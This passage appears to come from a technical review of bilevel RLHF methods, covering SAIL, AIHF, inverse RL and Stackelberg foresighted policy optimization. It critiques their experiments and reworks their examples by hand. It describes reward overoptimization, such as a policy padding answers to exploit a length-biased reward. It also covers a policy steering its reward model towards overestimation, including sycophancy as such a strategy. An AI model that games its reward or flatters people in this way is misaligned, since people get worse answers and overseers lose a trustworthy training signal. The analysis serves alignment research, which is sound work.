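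Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) were then trained on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers.

| Method | Phi-3 win rate | Phi-3 reward score | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 reward score | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.3% | 1,508 | 8.26 | 34.0% | 1,434 | 8.10 |
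| DPO | 34.2% | 1,637 | 8.44 | 39.1% | 1,685 | 8.05 |
| SAIL-DDP | 40.9% | 1,473 | 8.15 | 36.4% | 1,675 | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7% | 2,090 | 8.55 | 50.4% | 2,051 | 8.33 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3% | 2,495 | 8.37 | 47.2% | 2,587 | 8.61 |

The two variants that generate new responses had win rates 8 to 12.5 points higher than DPO's on both models. DDP won less often than DPO on Llama-3, although Ding and colleagues describe all three designs as improvements.

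The reward scores are weak evidence for DPR, because the same reward model labelled its training pairs and scored its final responses. DPR has the highest reward score on both models but a lower win rate than DPP. Reward overoptimization would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary disagreement between the reward model and GPT-4. The paper gives only final values, which are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

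### Fresh data or the extra gradient?

In their abstract, Ding and colleagues claim a significant improvement over state-of-the-art iterative RLHF, but their main baseline is offline DPO, which uses no new responses. They did not use iterative DPO or PPO as main baselines because of the compute these methods require. Isolating the effect of the generation term would require training on the same fresh pairs without the term, and none of the paper's tables includes such a run. Comparing the variants doesn't separate the effect of the term from that of fresh responses either, because DPP and DPR each add both.

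Fresh data alone could plausibly explain the gain. *Self-Exploring Language Models*, a paper on choosing more informative responses to compare, starts from the observation that feedback on a model's own outputs typically produces better reward models and better-aligned policies.

The sample code in the SAIL paper doesn't match the derivation, which is another reason for doubt. In the derivation, the generation term multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by $f_\theta$. The code multiplies it by $f_\theta$ divided by that log-probability. Since log-probabilities are negative, the division reverses the sign. For a pair with $f_\theta=-2$ and a response with a log-probability of −100, the coefficient is −2 in the derivation and +0.02 in the code. The code therefore makes both responses in a fresh pair more likely. Among responses of similar probability, this effect is strongest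 where the policy predicted the label worst. If the experiments ran this code, their gains can't be evidence for the derived gradient.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, reran DPO and SAIL on the same three models and two datasets. They also used GPT-4 to compare responses with those in the dataset, and counted ties separately.

| Model and dataset | Wins, DPO / SAIL | Ties, DPO / SAIL | Mean score gap, DPO / SAIL |
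|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 26% / 29% | 14% / 0% | −2.21 / −2.00 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0% / 1% | 7% / 8% | −2.58 / −2.11 |
| Phi-3, UltraFeedback | 11% / 15% | 15% / 60% | −1.16 / −0.15 |
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 22% / 23% | 24% / 29% | −0.93 / −0.70 |

SAIL's lead in wins shrinks to between 1 and 4 points. The percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test prompts, so a lead this small could easily be chance. SAIL still has the better mean score in all four comparisons, and on Phi-3 it turned many losses into ties, so a small advantage over offline DPO seems more likely than none. But Wu and colleagues were testing their own modification of SAIL, so they had little reason to tune the original, and their baseline was again DPO without fresh data.

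The only direct evidence for a hypergradient in language-model training is still the tweet-sentiment experiment by Zeng and colleagues, which used a different algorithm and a four-layer model.

### An objective with poor curvature

The modification that Wu and colleagues tested addresses a weakness in SAIL's objective. For policies in which only the final layer changes, their proof that the objective is strongly concave holds only near the reference policy. Strong concavity means that the objective has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. Under their assumptions, the implied preference probabilities in this region all lie between 41 and 59 percent. A useful policy will often need to leave this region, and training may then miss the best solution.

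One modification of SAIL adds a penalty $\gamma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which grows when the policy assigns low probability to responses the reference policy often gives. A large enough $\gamma$ makes the new objective strongly concave throughout a bounded region. The guarantee applies to the penalized objective, whose optimum differs from SAIL's.

The penalty raised the win rate from 29 to 43 percent for Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 23 to 34 percent for Llama-3. For Phi-3, it doubled the win rate to 30 percent but worsened the mean score from −0.15 to −0.30. This simple regularizer raised the win rate over SAIL's by more than SAIL had raised it over DPO's in all four comparisons, though in one the difference was only one percentage point.

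### What disappears with the reward model

The reduction treats the policy as exactly optimal for its implied reward. This is true by definition, because the implied reward is whatever reward would make the current policy optimal. A half-trained policy therefore implies a different reward from a fully trained one, and SAIL can't distinguish a poorly trained policy from a mistaken reward. In a two-level method, the reward model can be good even when the policy hasn't yet learned to score well on it, and more training closes the gap.

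The identity also assumes that responses come from $\pi_\theta$ itself. Ding and colleagues generated them with the settings each model's provider recommends. Such settings often make unlikely words even rarer, and the pairs then come from a distribution somewhat different from $\pi_\theta$.

A developer can still compute the implied reward of any response, but can't use it as an independent check on the policy because it changes with every policy update. A developer can freeze a separate reward model, test it on deliberately misleading answers, limit its rewards to a bounded range, or compare it with a second model before it influences the policy. DPO removes the separate reward model, but overoptimization still occurs.

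Errors in the labels also directly affect the policy. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that SAIL assumes a correct oracle and that training on the policy's own outputs can amplify the oracle's mistakes. They let the probability of each label be wrong by up to $\rho$ and minimize the worst-case loss. Reversing a label changes the loss on a pair by $|h_1-h_2|$, so the worst-case loss is the SAIL loss plus $\rho\,\mathbb{E}|h_1-h_2|$. The added term penalizes strong implied preferences.

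In a small simulated problem with 12 possible responses per prompt and a biased oracle, robust training lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 but raised the loss under correct labels from 0.6923 to 0.6931. An untrained reference policy has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.6931, whatever the labels. The robust policy had almost no implied preferences left, so it avoided the oracle's errors by learning almost nothing from the oracle.

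### Can a model correct itself with its own labels?

Consider one pair of responses. Let $\delta=h_1-h_2$ be the gap in implied reward and $p=\sigma(\delta)$ the policy's implied probability that the first is better. If the label comes from the policy, it favours the first response with probability $p$ and pushes $\delta$ up by $1-p$. Otherwise it pushes $\delta$ down by $p$. The average push is

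$$p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0.$$

On average, self-generated labels contribute nothing to the DPO term. The self-labelling term contributes $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which has the same sign as $\delta$ and so strengthens whatever preference the policy already has. If the first response is better but the policy gives it only a 30 percent chance of winning, $\delta$ is −0.85 and the contribution is −0.18, which pushes the policy further in the wrong direction.

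Human labels for the same pair can outweigh this. Suppose that 80 percent of annotators prefer the first response and that the policy supplies 40 percent of the training labels, the best share for DDP in the sweep. The policy then learns to prefer the first response whichever way it leaned before, but it becomes overconfident. Its preference settles at 92 percent instead of 80 with the self-labelling term at full strength, and at 83 percent with the term scaled to 0.2, as in DDP's best run. This overconfidence fits DDP's results on Llama-3, where it had a larger average gap in implied reward between preferred and rejected responses than DPO (4.30 against 3.32) but won less often.

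The newly generated responses in DPP have no human labels. Training on the dataset can still indirectly correct errors in their scores, because the same network scores every response. Self-labelling may also spread a preference that is right in most cases to cases where the model is unsure, but it spreads a systematic mistake just as easily. In the padded-answer example, a policy whose implied rewards depended on length would label the padded answer as better in at least 98 percent of its own comparisons.

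Self-labelling can nevertheless improve a model. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a DPO-trained model's implied rewards to label new preference data, then ran further rounds of DPO on that data. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, by more than 8 percent for every base model they tried, without outside feedback.

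Such gains don't require new information about what people want. Widening every gap in implied reward by the same factor has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. This helps if the penalty was too strong, but hurts if the penalty was limiting the effect of an error in the reward, as in the padded-answer example. Chen and colleagues guarded against one such error by adjusting the rewards so that the new preference data wouldn't favour longer responses. They could do this because they already knew to look for a length bias, which the model's own labels would not have revealed.

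## Fitting one reward to demonstrations and comparisons

Answers that people write contain information about their preferences that a model's own labels can't supply. The sequential pipeline uses these demonstrations only to fine-tune the starting policy and fits the reward model to comparisons alone. In *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fit a single reward function to both demonstrations and comparisons, a method they call Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). As mentioned earlier, this formulation splits into two separate problems when demonstrations get zero weight. The work has had several titles, and the ICLR version is Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*.

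### One reward, two datasets

For a language model that treats a whole response as one action, the AIHF problem is

$$\max_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_\theta(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

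Here $\pi_E$ represents the people who wrote the demonstrations, $\pi_0$ is an initial policy, $\theta$ denotes the reward model's parameters, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of demonstrations relative to comparisons. The comparison term scores the reward directly, while the demonstration term scores it through its optimal policy, by how likely that policy is to produce the demonstrations.

Unlike in PARL, both datasets in AIHF are fixed, so the developer can't lower the loss by steering the policy towards responses that are easy to compare.

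### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The demonstration term comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so an IRL method needs a rule for choosing among them. Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the most random policy whose average features match the expert's. For example, if a driver averages 50 km/h and two brakings per trip, the policy must match those averages but is otherwise as random as possible.

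Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, start instead from a bilevel problem. The upper level maximizes the likelihood of the expert's actions, and the lower level finds the best policy for the current reward plus an entropy bonus. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this problem is the dual of maximum-entropy IRL. The reward weights are the multipliers on the feature-matching constraints, and the two problems have the same optimal value. For these rewards, the likelihood is concave in the weights, so any stationary point is a global optimum. The formulation also allows neural-network rewards, but without the guarantee of a global optimum.

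One reason to learn a reward, even when the aim is to imitate the expert, is that it can still be useful after the environment changes. A robot that has learned only which movements to make may fail when its body or surroundings change, but a developer can use an accurate reward to train a new policy. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues report that their method outperformed other IRL and imitation methods on simulated robots, including in tests where they transferred the learned reward to a new environment.

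### The demonstration gradient

A-PARL needed an inverse Hessian to work out how the policy responds to the reward. For the demonstration term, the closed-form policy makes this unnecessary. Its logarithm is $r_\theta(x,y)/\beta-\log Z_\theta(x)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $\theta$. Differentiating $\log Z_\theta$ gives each response's reward gradient, weighted by the probability that the current policy produces it, and divided by $\beta$. Averaging over the demonstrations leaves

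$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log\pi_\theta]=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

An update along this gradient raises the reward of human responses and lowers the reward of the policy's responses. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues derive the same difference for agents that act over many steps, using discounted sums of reward gradients along the expert's and the policy's trajectories.

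If the reward model overrates some unusual response, the policy learns to produce it, so the response appears often in the policy's samples and rarely in the demonstrations. The update then lowers the reward for that response. A comparison dataset that never included the response can't correct the error in this way.

There is another way to write the demonstration term. Multiplied by $\beta$, and leaving out a constant, it equals

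$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[r_\theta(x,y)]-\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_\theta(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big\}.$$

The reward model is trained to score human responses above the policy's, while the policy is trained to close the gap. At the policy's optimum, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the bracketed value. A developer therefore follows the full hypergradient by optimizing the policy, sampling from it, and updating the reward while holding the policy fixed. For this term, anticipating the policy's response and repeatedly reacting to it have the same stationary points, unlike in the toll bridge example.

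### What demonstrations do to an overrated answer

In the padded-answer example, the pipeline learned to award one unit of reward per extra 50 words. With $\beta=1$, its policy produced the padded answer 42 percent of the time and had a mean true utility of 0.04. Suppose the developer adds ten demonstrations, each with the same weight as one comparison. Six give the correct 100-word answer and four give the wrong 50-word one, about the same mix as the reference policy produces.

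Under the pipeline's reward, the human answers average 0.6 units and the policy's answers average 2.58, so the demonstration gradient lowers the reward for length. Fitting both datasets together sets that reward at 0.44 units per extra 50 words. The policy now produces the padded answer only 6 percent of the time, and mean true utility rises to 0.60, barely above the reference policy's 0.59. The demonstrations have prevented the overoptimization, but raising the KL penalty weight to about 2.3 would have had the same effect.

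Better demonstrations make this policy worse because the reward depends on length alone and can't represent what is good about the correct answers. If nine of the ten demonstrations are correct, the ten are longer on average, and the fitted reward increases by 0.57 units per extra 50 words. The padded answer's share rises to 11 percent and mean true utility falls to 0.55. Supervised fine-tuning on the same ten answers, with no reward model, could achieve a mean true utility of 0.90.

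A reward model with a separate score for each answer avoids this problem. Since no demonstration contains the padded answer, fitting would keep lowering its score until the policy almost never produced it. But such a flexible reward removes much of the reason for the nested problem, because with demonstrations alone, the best policy would produce each answer as often as it appears in the demonstrations, as in supervised fine-tuning.

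### The alternating algorithm

Solving the policy problem completely before each reward update would be slow. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues instead alternate between single steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy under the current reward, including the entropy bonus.
2. Improve the policy once, by making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value.
3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the improved policy.
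4. Move the reward parameters along the difference between the two trajectories' reward gradients.

AIHF follows the same pattern and adds the gradient of the comparison loss to the reward update. Sampling from a partly trained policy introduces an error because the gradient formula requires the optimal policy. AIHF controls this error by changing the reward more slowly than the policy, as in the single-loop actor-critic algorithm.

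Zeng, Garcia and colleagues prove that reaching an approximate stationary point with tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ policy updates and as many reward updates. The proof assumes that the reward's gradients are bounded and change smoothly with its parameters. It also assumes that the agent's visits to states settle into a steady pattern under any policy, which doesn't hold for a language model writing one token at a time. The ICLR abstract also claims a finite-time guarantee for AIHF.

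The policy step in this algorithm uses exact action values, which are rarely available in practice. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues suggest replacing this step with a few updates of a standard method such as soft actor-critic. The theorem doesn't cover the error this approximation adds.

### Extra data or coupling?

Li and colleagues tested AIHF on language models and on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They report that it outperformed existing methods such as RLHF and DPO "by large margins", especially when high-quality comparisons were scarce. In the ICLR abstract, they instead report that the advantage was greatest when the amounts of demonstration and preference data were unbalanced.

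Extra data should help most when comparisons are scarce, whether or not the nesting matters. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which a method that did not solve a bilevel problem typically improved substantially when demonstrations were added to comparisons.

An example with two possible responses shows how much of the gain data alone can explain. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the initial policy produces each response half the time. The demonstration gradient is then the share of demonstrations containing the first response, minus the policy's probability of producing it. The comparison gradient is the share of comparisons that the first response wins, minus the same probability. One demonstration of a response therefore has the same effect as one comparison that it won, so AIHF pools the two datasets in this example.

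The pipeline also uses both datasets, but it combines them by multiplying odds. Fine-tuning makes the policy's odds match the demonstrations, and training against the reward multiplies those odds by the odds implied by the comparisons. Li and colleagues criticize this product form with an example in which two responses are equally good but one noisy comparison favours one of them. Suppose there are also ten demonstrations, five of each response. If nothing else limits the reward, the pipeline's reward gap grows without bound and its policy always produces the favoured response. AIHF pools the data, so five demonstrations and one comparison support that response out of eleven observations, and its policy produces it 55 percent of the time.

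Three kinds of comparison could separate extra data from coupling:

- Changing $\alpha$ shows whether demonstrations help, but setting it to zero removes the data and the coupling together.
- A developer could turn each demonstration into a fixed comparison in which the human answer beats a sample from the initial policy, then fit the reward once. The reward model would see the same human data, but the samples would not change as the policy improved. Any further gain from AIHF would come from updating those samples.
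- A developer could train one network on the DPO loss plus the ordinary fine-tuning loss on demonstrations. This uses the same human data and requires no samples from the policy.

Li and colleagues derive a loss of the last type by relaxing the constraint that the policy must be optimal for the reward. For whole responses, the closed-form link used to derive SAIL turns AIHF's comparison term into the DPO loss, and the demonstration term is already a fine-tuning loss. So if the reward model and the policy can represent every possible function, AIHF and the simpler loss have the same optimum. Any advantage of the two-level method would then have to come from how its networks generalize or how well training works. A comparison with plain DPO can't show such an advantage, because plain DPO has no demonstration term.

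### Learning a reward from data alone

Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, drop comparisons and recast maximum-likelihood training as a bilevel problem. The upper level chooses a reward to maximize the likelihood of the observed data. The lower level trains the model by policy gradient to maximize that reward plus an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$. They hope to bring some advantages of reinforcement learning, such as less forgetting of earlier skills, to tasks that have good data but no reward.

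Their reward $r(\hat y,y)$ scores the model's output $\hat y$ against the observed answer $y$, whereas the reward model in AIHF can score a response to a new prompt without a reference answer.

They solve the problem exactly when the data are normally distributed around a linear function of the input. With a single output, suppose the noise variance is $s^2$ and the reward is $-u(\hat y-y)^2$. The lower level finds the correct mean for any positive $u$, and its best variance $v$ maximizes $-uv+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log v$, which gives $v=\lambda/2u$. The upper level needs $v=s^2$, so the best penalty is $u=\lambda/2s^2$. With several outputs, the corresponding result is

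$$U^*=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

where $U$ is the matrix that weights squared errors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. The noisier an output, the less the reward should penalize errors in it.

With this reward, the lower level minimizes the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data})$, whereas maximum likelihood minimizes the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$. When the model can't fit the data exactly, minimizing the reverse divergence tends to concentrate the model on the most common outcomes. In the Gaussian case the model can fit exactly, so both methods have the same solution and only the path of training can differ. On synthetic data, Benechehab and colleagues found almost the same likelihood curve for both methods, but the model matched the data's mean and variance faster with the bilevel reward. An unscaled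 squared-distance reward sometimes shrank the model's variance towards zero.

They then trained models to predict the next state of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, on three datasets. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training method | Squared error (simple, medium, expert) | Negative log-likelihood (simple, medium, expert) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4.25, 4.59, 5.39 | 0.47, 0.73, 0.49 |
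| Unscaled squared-distance reward | 1.99, 2.41, 1.74 | 5.28, 7.96, 4.20 |
| Reward from estimated covariance | 2.30, 2.74, 1.98 | 2.67, 2.86, 2.90 |
| Reward from a bilevel solver | 1.90, 2.31, 1.76 | 2.08, 2.32, 2.08 |

Training directly on likelihood, the upper-level objective, gave much better likelihoods than the bilevel method did. The bilevel solver had a far lower squared error than maximum likelihood, but so did the unscaled reward, which involves no upper level. Compared with the unscaled reward, the learned reward mainly improved the likelihood. The covariance method may have done worse than the solver because it measures all the variation in the outputs, including variation that the inputs explain, while the theory requires only the noise.

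Benechehab and colleagues used only the covariance method in two classification tasks. Compared with maximum likelihood, it raised accuracy from 79.8 to 82.0 percent on credit defaults and from 48.6 to 52.4 percent on poker hands. The poker baseline is weak. About 50.1 percent of random five-card hands rank below a pair, so always guessing "nothing" would beat the baseline if the dataset has the natural frequencies of hands. The researchers ran no experiments on language models and list fine-tuning them as future work.

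### When demonstrations mislead

The demonstration gradient lowers the reward of responses that are more common among the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations. These include overrated responses, but also good ones that nobody happened to write, which limits a policy that has become better than the people it learned from.

Li and colleagues derive both terms of their objective from one model of human choice. Under this model, if the initial policy is neutral, people should write good answers about as reliably as they recognize them, but in practice recognizing them is easier. The published comparison term contains $r_\theta$, although the derivation implies that it should contain $r_\theta/\beta$. The two agree only when $\beta=1$.

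Suppose that people pick the better of two responses 90 percent of the time but write it only 60 percent of the time. With $\beta=1$, equal weights and an initial policy that produces each response half the time, AIHF pools the two rates and produces the better response 75 percent of the time. Starting from a policy fine-tuned on the demonstrations raises this to 79 percent. The pipeline multiplies the odds instead and reaches 93 percent. Pooling made AIHF less sensitive to a noisy comparison, but here it lowers the rate of better responses.

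With a stronger starting policy, the demonstrations can imply the wrong ranking of responses. If the initial policy already writes the better response 90 percent of the time, the demonstrations alone would imply that this response has the lower reward, because people write it less often than the policy does. Training on the comparisons alone would raise the policy's rate to 99 percent. AIHF with equal weights would raise it to only 92 percent, so the worse response would appear about six times as often as it would without the demonstrations.

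Lowering $\alpha$ reduces the harm but also weakens the protection against overrated outputs. A developer could instead use only demonstrations that annotators prefer to the current policy's answers, which would require new labels. Methods without comparisons can't check demonstrations this way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* proposes learning from demonstrations alone to avoid the noise, cost and privacy problems of preference data, so its results depend heavily on high-quality demonstrations.

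## The policy as leader

AIHF and PARL put the reward model at the upper level and the policy at the lower level. In iterative RLHF, the policy generates outputs first, and the developer then refits the reward model to judgments of those outputs. A developer could therefore train the policy to account for how its outputs will change the reward model. The policy would then be the leader and the reward model the follower.

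*STA-RLHF*, a 2024 workshop paper by Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues, proposed making the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. According to Gauthier and colleagues, it introduced the formulation and a nested gradient algorithm, but didn't derive the term that the policy's influence on the reward model adds to the gradient. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also makes the policy the leader, but its follower is a worst-case distribution of preferences instead of a reward model.

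### The steering term

Gauthier and colleagues start with a simple kind of feedback, in which people give each response a numerical rating equal to its true utility $U(x,y)$. The reward model's parameters are the best fit to ratings of the current policy's outputs:

$$\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]+\Omega(\phi),\qquad \ell=\tfrac12\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)^2 .$$

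Here $\Omega$ is a regularization term. The policy maximizes the usual KL-penalized objective, $J(\theta,\phi)$, but scores itself with the reward model that results from its own outputs. Its objective is $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla F=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

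Iterative RLHF follows only the policy gradient and omits the steering term, which measures how much a change in the policy's outputs would raise the learned reward by changing the reward model.

To make the steering term easier to interpret, Gauthier and colleagues express it with influence functions. Statisticians developed these to estimate how a fitted model would change if one observation counted slightly more. For a response $y$ the influence is

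$$\mathcal{I}(x,y)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(x,y;\phi^*),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the reward model's fitting loss. If the policy produces $y$ slightly more often, the reward parameters move in the direction $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$. Let $\bar g$ be the gradient of the learned reward with respect to $\phi$, averaged over the policy's outputs. The inner product of $\bar g$ and $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is then the effect of producing more of $y$ on the policy's average learned reward.

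Following the full gradient is therefore the same as ordinary policy training with a different reward for each response:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^*}(x,y)+\langle\bar g,\mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle = r_{\phi^*}(x,y)-\big(r_{\phi^*}(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r_{\phi^*}(x,y).$$

Gauthier and colleagues call $\tilde r$ the implicit effective reward. The second expression, which is for squared error, adjusts the learned reward of each response by the reward model's error on that response, multiplied by the gradient product $\bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r$. This product measures how strongly correcting the error would affect the scores of the policy's other outputs.

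### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues describe an "alignment collapse" that they say happens when training omits the steering term. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, usually ones with little training data, and its new outputs become the next training data. Even if refitting corrects one overrated region, the policy has already moved and goes on to reach others. Springer and colleagues had earlier used the same term for a different problem, the loss of safety behaviour during ordinary fine-tuning.

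The paper proves that an idealized version of iterative RLHF ends at a suboptimal point. In this version, a response is a vector $y$, the learned reward is $w^\top y$, and a penalty of $\tfrac\beta2\|y\|^2$ replaces the KL penalty. True utility is highest at a target point and falls off in every direction. In each round, the policy moves to its exact optimum, $y=w/\beta$, and the reward model takes one gradient step on the new rating.

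Every update to $w$ is then a multiple of $w$, so the policy can only move along the line it started on. It also overshoots the best point on that line. In the paper's linear experiment, true utility has a maximum of 10 at $(2,2,2)$, which is 3.46 from the origin. If the initial weights pointed straight at this target under the same settings, the policy without weight decay would settle 4.99 from the origin, where its true utility is about 5.0.

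The learned reward at that point is also 5.0, so the reward model doesn't overrate the policy's output there, but its slope is wrong. The linear reward predicts that moving further out will help, when it will hurt, and ratings of a single output can't reveal this error. The result is a stable point like the one in the toll bridge example.

A policy that anticipated the refit would do much better here. A fully refitted reward model will assign the true utility to whatever point the policy chooses, so the policy, as leader, in effect maximizes $U(y)-\tfrac\beta2\|y\|^2$. Its best choice has a true utility of 9.96. The paper's theorem covers only the process without foresight.

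### Foresighted policy optimization

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO) to restore the missing term. FPO adds a correction with weight $\gamma$ to the learned reward of each response. The exact correction, $\langle\bar g,\mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle$, is hard to compute because, like A-PARL, it requires an inverse Hessian.

Their relaxed form makes three simplifications. It replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, replaces the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient for the response itself, and uses the current reward model instead of a fully refitted one. For squared error this leaves

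$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(x,y)=-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2 .$$

The relaxed correction is closely related to TracIn, a 2020 method that estimates how one gradient step on a training example changes a model's loss on another example. Here both examples are the same response. The correction is proportional to how much a response's learned reward would change if people rated that response and the developer took one training step on the rating. It therefore penalizes overrated responses and gives a bonus to underrated ones.

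The relaxed form requires the true utility of every response it corrects, which in practice would mean asking people about each one. An earlier version of the paper avoided this by dropping the error and penalizing $\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi\|^2$ alone. This penalizes underrated responses as heavily as overrated ones.

The revised paper uses a lookahead form instead, which infers the error from the reward model's own recent changes. It is easiest to explain for pairs. Suppose that $y$ comes from the policy and $y'$ from a fixed reference policy. Let $\delta$ be the reward model's overconfidence in $y$, meaning its predicted probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the true probability. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the pair changes the margin $m=r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')$ by approximately

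$$\Delta m\approx-\eta\,\delta\,\|\nabla_\phi m\|^2 .$$

The margin falls if the model was overconfident and rises if it was underconfident. The lookahead form therefore compares the margins from two successive versions of the reward model and uses the change to estimate $\delta$. This comparison needs no preference labels beyond those used to train the reward model.

| Form | Correction for a pair | Requires true preferences for each candidate |
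|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\langle\bar g,\mathcal I_{BT}(x,y,y')\rangle$ | Yes |
| Relaxed | $-\delta\,\langle\nabla_\phi r(y),\;\nabla_\phi r(y)-\nabla_\phi r(y')\rangle$ | Yes |
| Lookahead | The relaxed form with an estimate of $\delta$ | No |

$\mathcal I_{BT}$ is the influence function for the Bradley–Terry loss.

For single responses, the relaxed correction always opposes the reward model's error, because a squared length can't be negative, but for pairs it may not. Suppose the learned reward is a weight times a single feature, which equals 1 for $y$ and 3 for $y'$. The inner product is then $1\times(1-3)=-2$, and an overconfident score for $y$ receives a bonus. Replacing the inner product with $\|\nabla_\phi r(y)-\nabla_\phi r(y')\|^2$ would ensure that the correction opposes the error.

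### When foresight helps people

The policy in this game maximizes learned reward, so foresight alone gives it no incentive to serve people better. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a higher value of the leader's objective doesn't imply higher true utility, but they argue that a foresighted policy stays where the reward model is accurate. Whether it does depends on the kind of feedback and the design of the reward model.

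With ratings, a common feature of reward models makes the argument exactly right. Suppose the model adds an adjustable constant to every score, as the output layer of a neural network usually does, and that nothing penalizes the constant's size. Fitting by squared error then makes the average learned reward of the policy's outputs equal to their average rating. If the averages differed, shifting the constant would reduce the error. The leader's objective therefore becomes

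$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}[U(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the true objective. The gradient product in the effective reward equals 1 for every response, and the effective reward is simply $U(x,y)$.

This holds even when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. In the padded-answer example, suppose people rate the answers at their true utilities and the reward model is a constant plus a multiple of length. With $\beta=1$, repeated small refits settle at a mean true utility of 0.61. A foresighted policy reaches 0.80 and produces the correct answer 81 percent of the time and the padded one 0.2 percent of the time.

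But if the effective reward of each response is the rating people gave it, the reward model is redundant, because the developer could train the policy on the ratings directly. Developers use reward models because they can't ask people to rate every output during training.

Without the adjustable constant, the gradient product can be negative, and foresight can then make the policy worse. The paper's linear reward, $r=w^\top y$, has no such constant. Suppose that a policy can mix two responses, a good one with $y=1$ and a utility of 1, and a bad one with $y=-1$ and a utility of −5. If the policy always produces the good response, the fitted weight is 1, and the policy's learned and true rewards are both 1. If it instead produces the bad response one time in eight, the low ratings make the reward model's slope steeper, which raises both the fitted weight and the good response's learned reward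 to 1.5.

| Policy | Fitted weight | Mean learned reward | Mean true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the good response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad response one time in eight | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.25 |

The second policy is the leader's optimum. It does worse on some outputs, which inflates the scores of the rest. Iterative RLHF does not account for this effect, so it would converge to always producing the good response.

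The effective reward shows why this happens. When the policy always produces the good response, the reward model gives the bad one a score of −1, an overestimate of 4. The gradient product is −1, so the exact correction adds 4, raising the bad response's effective reward to 3, compared with 1 for the good one. The relaxed correction would subtract 4 at $\gamma=1$, lowering the score to the true utility of −5. In this example, FPO's relaxed form protects people from the bad response because it departs from the exact Stackelberg solution that motivates it.

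Gauthier and colleagues explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards overestimation. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that accounting for steering is enough to prevent exploitation.

### Comparisons have no zero point

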